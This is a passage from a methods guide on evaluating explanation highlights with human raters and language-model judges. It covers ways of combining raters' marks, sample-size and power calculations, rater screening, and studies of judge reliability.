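The researchers then trained classifiers whose attention weights served as highlights. These are the results for their best-performing models of one type, which learns to direct its attention toward the marked words. The table gives two of the ERASER benchmark's overlap scores, one for matching spans and one for ranking words:

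| Marks used in training | HateXplain: span match | HateXplain: ranking | HateBRXplain: span match | HateBRXplain: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Union | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Graded shares | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that softer representations (union and graded shares) generally do better. The table supports this only for ranking on HateXplain. On HateBRXplain, majority marks did better on both scores, by a wide margin for span match. More worryingly, random words gave the highest span-match score on HateXplain, so that score can't be used to choose between rules there.

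For another type of model, moving from majority to union on HateXplain raised the span-match score from 0.14 to 0.50 but lowered the ranking score from 0.75 to 0.24, even though both scores measure plausibility. Graded training also did well in this study but badly in Tsukamoto and Li's, which used the same posts. The graded models here also used graded labels and a different training objective, so the way of combining marks is not the only thing that changed. An experimenter should choose the rule for combining marks before seeing any scores, then repeat the analysis with at least one other rule. If a different attribution method then scores best, the result depends on how much raters had to agree before a word counted.

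### Whether to keep the disagreement

The argument for keeping a minority answer is that it may be a reasonable reading of the evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues studied posts that some raters called hate speech and others called offensive. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 58 percent marked words that overlapped by more than half, and some marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, which was not a significant difference. The raters often seem to have found the same evidence but disagreed about how serious it was.

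This makes careless reading a less likely cause of the disagreement but doesn't rule it out. Everyone highlights an obvious slur, including someone who has misunderstood the difference between the two labels. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters, a 2-to-1 vote could come from one person misreading the post.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues more broadly that in subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, majority votes suppress the views of minority groups, and that pursuing high agreement scores encourages researchers to remove raters who dissent. That is a serious risk when the dissenting raters are the people a post targets. The review goes too far in saying that high agreement requires removing divergent raters or answers, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement.

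Combining raters' answers into a single answer is easiest to justify when the question has one correct answer. For example, a cited passage either contains the date in a claim or it doesn't, so a rater who missed the date made a mistake. A single answer is also easier to act on than a 3 to 2 vote when someone has to decide whether to show a citation to users.

Keeping raters' disagreement doesn't always produce better models either. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each frequent rater. On posts with disagreement, the classifiers' accuracy was 57.9, 57.7 and 54.5 percent, respectively. On posts between hate speech and offensive, the classifier with separate outputs had lower average confidence in its errors (0.50 instead of 0.71), which helps if people will check its uncertain cases.

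For most relevance tests, the experimenter can compare methods by their average share of "relevant" votes and give the majority result beside it. The experimenter should also keep the original answers, because vote shares don't show who voted for what. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that different patterns of answers can produce identical shares. If every highlight gets two "relevant" votes out of three, one strict rater may have rejected everything, or each rater may have rejected some of the highlights. Dropping or retraining a rater might make sense only in the first case. The paper recommends keeping anonymous rater identifiers and recording a missing answer separately from a "no". It also calls low agreement "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause could be a careless rater, a vague question or an ambiguous text.

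### What to report

Here is how the hotel-review test might look, with three raters for each sentence. The numbers are hypothetical and match the earlier totals of 72 and 51 relevant sentences out of 100:

| | Method's sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 relevant, 0 irrelevant | 58 | 33 |
| 2 relevant, 1 irrelevant | 14 | 18 |
| 1 relevant, 2 irrelevant | 10 | 17 |
| 0 relevant, 3 irrelevant | 18 | 32 |
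| Relevant by majority | 72 | 51 |
| Share of "relevant" votes | 71% | 51% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.75) | 0.53 (0.41 to 0.66) |

The accompanying text should state the rules behind the table:

Three raters independently answered "relevant" or "irrelevant" for each sentence. We calculated alpha from the answers they gave before any discussion, and calculated its interval by resampling reviews. A sentence's result is the answer given by at least two raters. No answers were missing, so ties could not occur.

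If ties can occur, the last sentence should instead say how they were handled, for example: "Four items split 2 to 2. We counted them as irrelevant, and counting them as relevant would raise the method's total from 72 to 76."

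## How many raters and how many items

In the hotel-review test, three raters judge each of the method's 100 sentences, for a total of 300 ratings. Those ratings could come from three people who each read every review, or from 300 people who each read one. Many published studies do not report which arrangement they used. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations of text summarisers and found that only 26 fully described how they divided the work among raters.

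The number of items, the number of ratings per item and the number of distinct raters limit different claims:

| Claim | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|
| Most people find this sentence relevant | Ratings of that sentence |
| Method A's highlights are relevant more often than method B's | Number of reviews, and distinct raters |
| Other people would reach the same result | Distinct raters |

### Claims about a single item

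If four of five raters call "the staff were rude" relevant, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would agree runs from about 38% to 96%, so the experimenter can't be sure that most of them would. If 16 of 20 raters call it relevant, the share is still 80%, but the interval narrows to between 58% and 92%.

For average ratings, researchers usually calculate reliability, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of raters. If ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

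kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, turns this into a rule for choosing k. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings per item, rounded up, which is five if ρ is 0.4. Reaching 0.90 takes 9(1 − ρ)/ρ, or 14 ratings for the same ρ. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, needed about 14 raters per item to reach 0.90 when people saw the items out of context, but 25 to 29 when they saw them in context. Raters judge highlights in context too, so the larger numbers may be the better guide.

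A comparison of methods doesn't need ratings of single items to be as reliable as this. Steen and Markert had 60 people rate the coherence of summaries from four systems and of human-written ones. Agreement on individual summaries was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. But when they split the data into halves with no raters or documents in common, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.96. The wide gap between the best and worst sources inflated that correlation, but the result still shows that errors on single items can largely cancel out in the averages.

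### One verdict per item

In the simplest case, the experimenter draws reviews at random and gets one verdict on each. To estimate an approval rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the number of reviews is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

For a rate of 70 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 reviews. Halving the margin requires four times as many reviews. If the experimenter wants this precision separately for correct and wrong predictions, each group needs 323 reviews.

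To compare two methods, the experimenter also has to choose the statistical power, the probability that the test detects a real difference. With 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of reviews per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference with 80 percent power takes 354 reviews per method if the true rates are 70 and 60 percent, and 1,374 if they are 70 and 65 percent. One in five studies of that size would still miss the difference.

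These numbers assume that each method gets its own reviews. For the paired design used earlier, if s is the share of reviews with different verdicts and d is the difference between the approval rates, the number of reviews is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d². For a difference of 10 points:

| Share of reviews with different verdicts | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 46% (verdicts unrelated) | 354 |
| 39% (as in the hotel example) | 299 |
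| 30% | 228 |
| 20% | 150 |

Pairing, or testing both methods on the same reviews, helps most when the methods usually succeed or fail on the same ones. Even when the verdicts on the two methods are unrelated, pairing halves the number of reviews to collect, because each review is used to test both.

All of this also assumes that the reviews are independent. Ten complaints about the same broken lift are closer to one review than to ten. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) faced this problem in a study of medical chatbots, where 480 items came from only ten medical questions. It planned its sample with a standard correction called the design effect,

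1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is now the correlation within a group. The total divided by the design effect is the equivalent number of independent items. With 48 items per question, a correlation of just 0.05 would reduce 480 items to the equivalent of about 143.

### Several ratings of the same item

The same correction applies when several people rate one highlight, because their answers tend to agree. Five ratings of each of 100 highlights make 500 ratings. If two ratings of the same highlight correlate at 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so they carry as much information about the method's approval rate as 192 independent ratings. For 100 reviews and a rate of 70 percent:

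| Ratings per review | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 3 | 300 | 167 | ±7.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 192 | ±6.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 217 | ±6.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 250 | ±5.7 |

Collecting more ratings of the same 100 reviews cannot bring the margin down to 5 points, because the reviews are themselves a sample. Collecting one rating for each of 500 reviews would give a margin of 4 points.

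The more raters agree, the less a second or third rating of the same sentence adds to the first. In the hotel example, alpha was 0.62. If the correlation between ratings of the same sentence is about the same, the 300 ratings provide only as much information as about 134 independent ones.

### Why a few people are not enough

The table assumes that new people rate each review. If the same five people rate all of them, their habits affect the whole study. Some people accept almost any complaint as evidence, while others want a sentence that settles the matter, and more reviews don't average this out. The squared standard error of an approval rate has three parts:

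item variance / items + rater variance / raters + remaining variance / ratings.

Suppose raters' personal approval rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes the rater variance 0.01. With an average rate of 70 percent and the correlation of 0.4 from before, the item variance is 0.084 and the remaining variance is 0.116. Then:

| Reviews | Distinct raters | Total ratings | Margin of error |
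|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±10.9 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | ±9.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | ±6.7 |

Collecting five times as many ratings from the same five people narrows the margin of error less than collecting the original number from 100 people. The true margins for five raters are even wider, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary.

Studies with many items and few raters are common. *SHOE* (Noack, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a measure of similarity between descriptions of actions against human ratings of 500 pairs, but only five people supplied the ratings. One gave the lowest score more often than the others did, while another gave the highest score most often. The study supports claims about how those five people rate similarity but is weak evidence about anyone else. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*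 (2025) found 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. Only six of them acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

In a comparison of two methods, differences in raters' strictness cancel out if every rater judges both methods equally often. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that raters still vary in how they respond to the difference between conditions, which here are the two methods. For instance, one rater may prefer long highlights and another short ones. If method A marks longer passages, a study with three raters could favor either method, depending on who took part.

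Ordinary significance tests don't account for raters' individual preferences. Steen and Markert simulated evaluations in which raters had such preferences but the systems were equally good on average. Each evaluation had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people did all the rating, standard tests reported a significant difference in about 40 percent of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 60 raters, the false-positive rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

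### What the simulation studies found

Several groups have used real ratings to simulate studies of different sizes. Their advice on whether to add more items or more ratings per item seems to conflict.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 language-technology conference. In 69 percent of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Card and colleagues used larger datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, then simulated new experiments. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave too little statistical power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

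Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. In one of their examples, 65 percent of all people prefer system B to system A, but a sample of 25 people detects this only about 30 percent of the time. For the result to be significant, at least 18 of the 25 (72 percent) must choose B, so any significant result in B's favour overstates the preference.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item. They had professional translators give nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations, with three people rating each document. They then drew many smaller studies from this data and checked how often a repeat study preserved the direction of every significant difference. Results were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.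 Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even with 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed for a common measure, mean absolute error, which they calculated as the average gap between a model's mean response to an item and people's mean response. Extra items helped more than extra ratings for another measure, the number of items on which one model comes closer to people than the other. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied answers in categories, which are closer to "relevant" and "irrelevant". On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item.

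Both studies treated answers to different items as unrelated, as if nobody rated more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling people along with their rating habits. For 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100. For a set of social-media comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings required rose from 500 to 1,000. These values are approximate because the researchers tested only widely spaced numbers above ten ratings per item. For accuracy, which compares majority answers, the comments needed five times as many ratings in total, but one rating per item was still best.

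Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies tried to measure. Riley and colleagues compared average scores, where an error on one document can offset an error on another. Errors don't offset each other in mean absolute error, which requires a good estimate of people's average response to each item. With only one yes-or-no rating per highlight, the estimated share of people who find it relevant is always 0 or 100 percent.

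The three studies of ratings per item simulated a worse model by disturbing its responses in the same general way on every item. If a model is about equally worse everywhere, a few items can reveal it. Real attribution methods probably differ more from case to case. One may do well on long complaints and badly on short praise. With 1,000 ratings in total, collecting 100 per item covers only ten items, which would be a poor sample of both kinds of review.

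Some designs also differ in the number of distinct raters. In the simulations by Card and colleagues, adding workers per item also added people to the study, so some of the benefit may come from sampling more people. Riley and colleagues used small pools of trained professionals and warn that their advice may apply less well to non-experts.

Finally, the total number of ratings needed depends on the size of the difference between the models. In the 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues, a comparison using accuracy required 5,000 ratings of the chatbot conversations to detect the difference when the worse model had 30 percent of its responses altered. With 20 percent altered, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

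Most relevance tests compare the average share of "relevant" votes, and for these it is better to spread the ratings across more reviews and more people. But testing whether an automatic judge predicts how much people disagree about each highlight requires many ratings per highlight.

### Analysing repeated raters and items

A mixed-effects model estimates the difference between methods while allowing raters and reviews to vary. For yes-or-no answers it can take this form:

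log-odds of "relevant" = average + method + rater + rater's preference between methods + review + review's difference between methods.

The rater and review terms are random effects, so the model treats these people and texts as samples from larger groups. In the R package lme4, the formula is `relevant ~ method + (method | rater) + (method | review)`, fitted using `glmer` with `family = binomial`. If each highlight has only one rating, the model can't separate a review's difference between methods from noise, so the last term becomes `(1 | review)`. Because log-odds are hard to interpret, the report should also give the difference between methods in percentage points.

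The bootstrap described earlier for kappa does a similar job with fewer assumptions, as long as it redraws raters as well as reviews. If every rater has judged every review, the program draws reviews and raters separately, both with replacement. It then recalculates the difference between the methods from the answers that the drawn raters gave to the drawn reviews. Repeats multiply, so an answer counts six times if its rater was drawn twice and its review three times.

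If separate groups of raters worked on separate batches of reviews, the program should draw whole batches first, then reviews and raters within each batch. Steen and Markert suggest the simpler alternative of averaging the results in each batch and treating the batches as independent observations.

The bootstrap can't make up for having very few raters. Resampling three raters gives only ten different combinations, including three in which the same person appears three times. A mixed-effects model doesn't solve the problem either, because it would have to estimate how much people differ using only three people.

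A simple test on majority verdicts, such as McNemar's test for paired data, is defensible when many people each judge a few reviews. In the hotel example, 30 reviews favoured the method's sentence and nine favoured the random one, so McNemar's test gives p < 0.001. If the same three people judged every review, that p-value could be far too small.

### Choosing the numbers

The experimenter should start with a pilot of, say, 40 reviews, with one highlight from each method and four ratings of each highlight. If 20 people share the work equally, each gives 16 ratings. The pilot shows how long the task takes and whether people understand the question.

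The pilot's difference between methods is too noisy to plan around, so it is better to use the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, enough for 80 percent power to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more between automatic measures and people's ratings. It argued that a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That's a reasonable way to set a threshold, but the study could easily have missed correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 explanations.

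What the pilot should supply is the variances. For planning, an ordinary linear mixed model is convenient because it gives them on the scale of proportions. Suppose the difference between methods varies by 0.12 across reviews and by 0.01 across raters, and each rating has a remaining variance of 0.12. The squared standard error of the overall difference is then

0.12 / reviews + 0.01 / raters + 2 × 0.12 / (reviews × ratings per highlight).

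Here are four ways to spend 800 ratings, with each rater judging both methods equally often:

| Reviews | Ratings per highlight | Distinct raters | Power to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 80 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 80 | 63% |
| 400 | 1 | 8 | 58% |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 44% |

The figures for eight raters are slightly optimistic, for the same reason as the margins for five. Since a pilot with 20 people gives only a rough estimate of rater variance, the experimenter should also calculate power with higher values. If the rater variance were 0.02, the design in the top row would still have 84 percent power, but with eight raters its power would fall to 40 percent.

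Ideally, the same person would judge both methods on the same text. Riley and colleagues found that rankings of translation systems were much more stable when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document. But each rater should see a text only once, so a compromise is to give each rater equal numbers of highlights from each method, taken from different reviews. A similar arrangement also made the translation rankings considerably more stable, though usually not as much.

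One rating per highlight is the best split only when extra reviews cost nothing apart from the ratings. If preparing a review costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings to collect for it is about

√(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

With ρ at 0.4 and c at 4, this is 2.4, and two or three ratings are equally efficient. Five ratings would cost about 11 percent more for the same precision. With only one rating per highlight, the experimenter also can't measure agreement between raters, but could do so by collecting two extra ratings of each highlight for a random 50 of the 400 reviews, which adds 200 ratings.

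For more complicated designs, simulation is easier than formulas. The experimenter writes a program that repeatedly generates artificial answers with the pilot's variances and the chosen difference, then runs the planned analysis on them. The share of runs that find the difference is the estimated power, which has its own sampling error. *Power Analyses*, a workshop tutorial, recommends the R packages simr and faux for these simulations. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) ran 300 simulations and estimated 87 percent power with 60 participants, with an interval from 83 to 91 percent. It counted a simulation as a success if the analysis recovered the right ranking of systems, which suits a study that aims to rank them.

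Such targets need care when there are few systems. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesisers, needed about 200 raters to reach a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with the full study's ranking for five systems, but only about 100 for seven. This may be partly because swapping two neighbours lowers rho to 0.90 in a list of five, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven.

Before collecting the main data, the experimenter should preregister the plan by posting a dated copy in a public registry. The plan should include the number of reviews, ratings per highlight and distinct raters, the maximum number of ratings per person, the main comparison, the statistical model, and the rules for excluding raters. It should also include a rule for when to stop collecting data, because testing for significance after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant result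 raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 14 percent.

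## Crowd workers, experts and language models as raters

Almost anyone can judge whether "the staff were rude" supports the label "negative", but few people can judge whether a passage supports a legal finding. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one, Bul'ková v. Slovakia, a woman filed a civil action over a flat in March 1999, and the district court dismissed it in February 2003. Most readers would take those dates for background, but a human rights lawyer would see possible evidence of a violation, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time.

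The choice of raters also depends on the claim. Lawyers should judge whether a passage supports a legal finding, but they are the wrong people to ask whether the public finds it convincing. Experts may recognise a case and judge the highlight from memory, so Namazov and colleagues chose cases that their experts didn't know.

### Screening crowd workers

The strictest common form of screening keeps only raters who agree with the researchers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) screened raters this way for GopherCite, a language model that answered questions and quoted a source for each answer. Raters judged whether an answer was a reasonable reply, whether the quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true, and which of two answers they preferred. All the raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language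 and had a degree.

In the first round, 100 crowd workers rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. Workers had to match the researchers at least 85 percent of the time on each of the three judgements, and 24 of them did. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all of the training data.

A test of 20 items is short for this purpose. If the questions are yes-or-no and the pass mark is 17, a rater who agrees with the researchers 75 percent of the time in the long run has a 23 percent chance of passing, while one who agrees 90 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of failing. With 60 questions and the same 85 percent threshold, the weaker rater's chance of passing falls to about 5 percent.

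This kind of screening leaves raters who interpret the question as the researchers do. That is useful when the researchers want many consistent labels, but high agreement among these raters is poor evidence that other people would agree. For two of their three evaluations, Menick and colleagues used new raters who had passed only an attention check.

The check had four easy examples. After each answer, the page showed the correct answer and explained it, so the check also served as training. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, about 15 percent of people. Because they expected these losses, they collected six ratings per item from the new raters instead of the three they used with the screened pool.

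If the four examples were yes-or-no questions, someone who guessed would pass 31 percent of the time. Someone who always answered "yes" would pass if at least three of the right answers were "yes". A hotel-review test could use six or eight examples, half of them with an irrelevant highlight such as "Tuesday". The right answers should be obvious, because a disputed example would remove strict or lenient raters instead of careless ones. Researchers should report how many people failed and whether including them changes the result.

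Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, went further in selecting people to rate written explanations. Of 700 crowd workers who took a qualification test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers picked 28 of those by hand. They had dropped a requirement about where workers lived because it kept out skilled people. A pool like this can apply detailed criteria carefully, but its members aren't typical readers.

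### Asking raters to justify their answers

Raters can also give a reason with each answer, which makes careless clicking harder. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested this with 10,000 judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it.

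Ratings that came with an excerpt were more reliable, even when the analysis ignored the excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues had expected this because finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. A generic check, such as asking for the third word on the page, is weaker because a worker can spot it, answer it and still click at random on everything else. The study got good results without restricting who could take part.

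The excerpts added little time, at least for workers who had done 20 or more tasks. They averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. But these workers had chosen to keep going, and nobody gets that much practice in a relevance test where each person judges ten reviews. In an earlier study of movie reviews, marking the reasons doubled the time.

Kutlu and colleagues also tried a two-stage design, in which a second worker reads the first worker's rating and excerpt, then confirms or changes the rating. This can catch mistakes cheaply. But the second answer isn't independent of the first, so the experimenter shouldn't count it as an independent rating when calculating agreement.

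In the hotel-review test, raters label the review and mark the deciding sentence before they see any highlight. Like the excerpt, this step helps identify raters who aren't reading, since someone who marks "We arrived on Tuesday" as the reason for a negative label probably hasn't read the review. It is a weaker safeguard than it would have been in 2020, because a worker can now paste the review into a chatbot and copy the sentence it picks.

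### The European Court study

Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a case's text whether the Court found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two methods to highlight the text behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a small set of connected passages that preserve the prediction when kept and undo it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the highlights that, by its own measure, affect the prediction most.

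The researchers chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, and marked the text that supported this outcome. Expert B then judged Expert A's passages and both methods' highlights for all ten cases, which made 30 sets. For each set, Expert B answered two questions:

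1. Taken together, do these passages support the finding of a violation?
2. Are they sufficient to infer that a violation occurred?

Expert B saw only the marked text. Four legal experts had written the guidelines for these judgements by labelling 12 pilot decisions in four rounds and discussing their disagreements after each.

The table lists Expert B's verdicts alongside two measurements of the classifier. Sufficiency is how well the classifier maintains its confidence when given only the highlights, and comprehensiveness is how far its confidence falls when they are removed. Both are normalised against a blank text, and higher scores are better.

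| | MaRC | ISR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that failed both of Expert B's questions | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | not judged |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

MaRC did best on both measurements, which is not surprising because its search optimises for nearly the same two properties. Even so, Expert B found its highlights neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of ten cases. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts.

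That may be true, but the form of the highlights could also explain many of the rejections. Both methods could start or stop a highlight in the middle of a sentence, and Expert B complained of broken snippets such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28". For one case about a flat in Moscow, ISR returned 25 fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and Expert B called them random words. A lawyer would reject such text even if the classifier had relied on a sound legal ground in the same sentence. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages, but fewer words in total than MaRC.

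Expert B could also have easily told from the format which highlights came from a human. In the study's examples, the methods' highlights appear in lower case with odd spacing and markers for unknown characters, while Expert A's passages look like ordinary prose.

A follow-up could extend every fragment to the full sentence and print all the sets in the same style. Extending the fragments adds words that the method didn't choose, so the follow-up should extend random fragments too. If an expert still rejected the method's sentences about as often as the random ones, broken text would no longer be a good explanation for the rejections. The original study had no random highlights for Expert B to judge. It also reports only that Expert A's passages were far more sufficient, without giving a count, so it's hard to tell how strict Expert B was.

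Relying on one expert makes this worse, because another lawyer might accept more or fewer of the sets. In an earlier phase, several experts judged single fragments from five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. They judged that only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. This suggests that Expert B's low opinion of the highlights was not unusual, but the earlier experts answered a different question, and the fragments they saw were just as broken.

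Ten cases are also too few to rank the methods. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 40% to 89% for MaRC and 60% to 98% for ISR, and a paired test on a difference of two cases can't give a p-value below 0.5. A larger study would have been expensive, since the researchers put the cost of the expert work at thousands of euros. But the same budget would have been better spent on having two experts judge whole sentences from MaRC and from random selection, leaving out ISR.

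### Language models in place of people

Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce Expert B's verdicts. Three open models from 2024 judged the same 30 sets. The best Cohen's kappa with Expert B was 0.40 for sufficiency, from Llama 3.1, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. For support, the best was 0.29, with an interval that included zero. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The study also had no second human judge, so we don't know what kappa another lawyer would have reached.

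The models sometimes agreed much more with each other than with the expert. Given polished versions of Expert B's comments on other cases, Gemma and Mixtral had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.21 and 0.19 with Expert B. A vote among three models may therefore repeat a mistake they share.

ACORN tested whether a model could be useful as a rater alongside people. Five people rated each of its 3,500 written explanations on eight criteria, such as which answer the explanation supports and whether it contains unnecessary information. Brassard and colleagues replaced some of the human raters with a model and measured how well the resulting majority rating matched that of all five people. The models dated from 2024.

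Adding a model to one human rater raised the correlation by 0.016, and adding it to two raised it by 0.019. With three human raters, the model lowered the correlation slightly, and with four it made almost no difference. Adding a third person to two human raters gave a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 when a model was added instead. However, this comparison favours people, because the third person's ratings were part of the five-person majority used as the standard, and the model's were not.

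Researchers can also train a model specifically to predict people's ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* for explanations of image classifiers. Most of the explanations were coloured maps of the important regions. The researchers trained their system, PASTA, on ratings from 24 people, with five ratings for each explanation and question. They tested it on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data.

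One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the predicted class. PASTA's predictions had a weighted kappa of 0.47 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.85 for a single person. A second question was whether the explanation was easy to understand, and there the kappas were 0.24 and 0.73. Each person's own rating helped determine the most common rating, so the true gaps are somewhat smaller, but a kappa of 0.24 is still too low for PASTA to replace human raters on the second question.

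### The question a model judge answers

Recent models can do much better, but even a good judge is little help if it is asked the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026) studied explanations of why a rule system had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

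For 37 percent of the explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, changing the facts named would still have left the person denied. Three language models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true and whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed. Because the decisions followed explicit rules, a program could compute which changes would succeed.

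The judges gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations a 4 or 5 when asked whether the reasons were true. The table shows the AUROC of their ratings, which is the probability that an explanation that worked gets a higher rating than one that didn't. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
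| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The low scores in the first column show that a high rating for truth is almost no evidence of usefulness. The judges could still have been right about the reasons, since an explanation can be true and useless. In the second column, Qwen did far worse than GPT-6 Luna on the same question, so asking the right question isn't enough to get reliable ratings. Arunkumar could detect this difference only because the correct answers were available.

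The order of questions also had an effect. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of an explanation's overall quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when they came right after the question about acting on the explanation, but 0.89 when they were made in a separate prompt. An experimenter who wants to measure relevance and sufficiency separately should therefore ask a model about each in its own prompt.

Only part of this applies to the hotel-review test. A judge can say whether "rude" supports "negative", but the reasons for a neural classifier's decision aren't written down as rules. The judge would have to guess whether deleting "rude" would change the label, while the experimenter could delete the word and run the classifier.

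### When the explanation sways the judge

A model judge may also accept a wrong answer because the explanation sounds reasonable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, from October 2026, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. These are the average shares of answers they rejected:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
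|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Accepting more right answers made up for most of the extra mistakes, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would not have revealed the problem on its own. Arguments written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain explanations, while generic text with no specific support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter.

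In a separate test, 12 of the judges rejected 57.5 percent of wrong answers with an explanation alone, and 50.3 percent when a red box also highlighted the object that the answer named. The box only located the object, so when the answer was wrong, it drew attention to the wrong object.

The effect varied a lot between models. In the main test, seeing an explanation lowered open models' rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw one. Having judges answer the question themselves first helped on average, and so did telling them to be conservative. But the instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0, so an experimenter has to test such a fix on the model that will do the judging.

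### Validating a substitute rater

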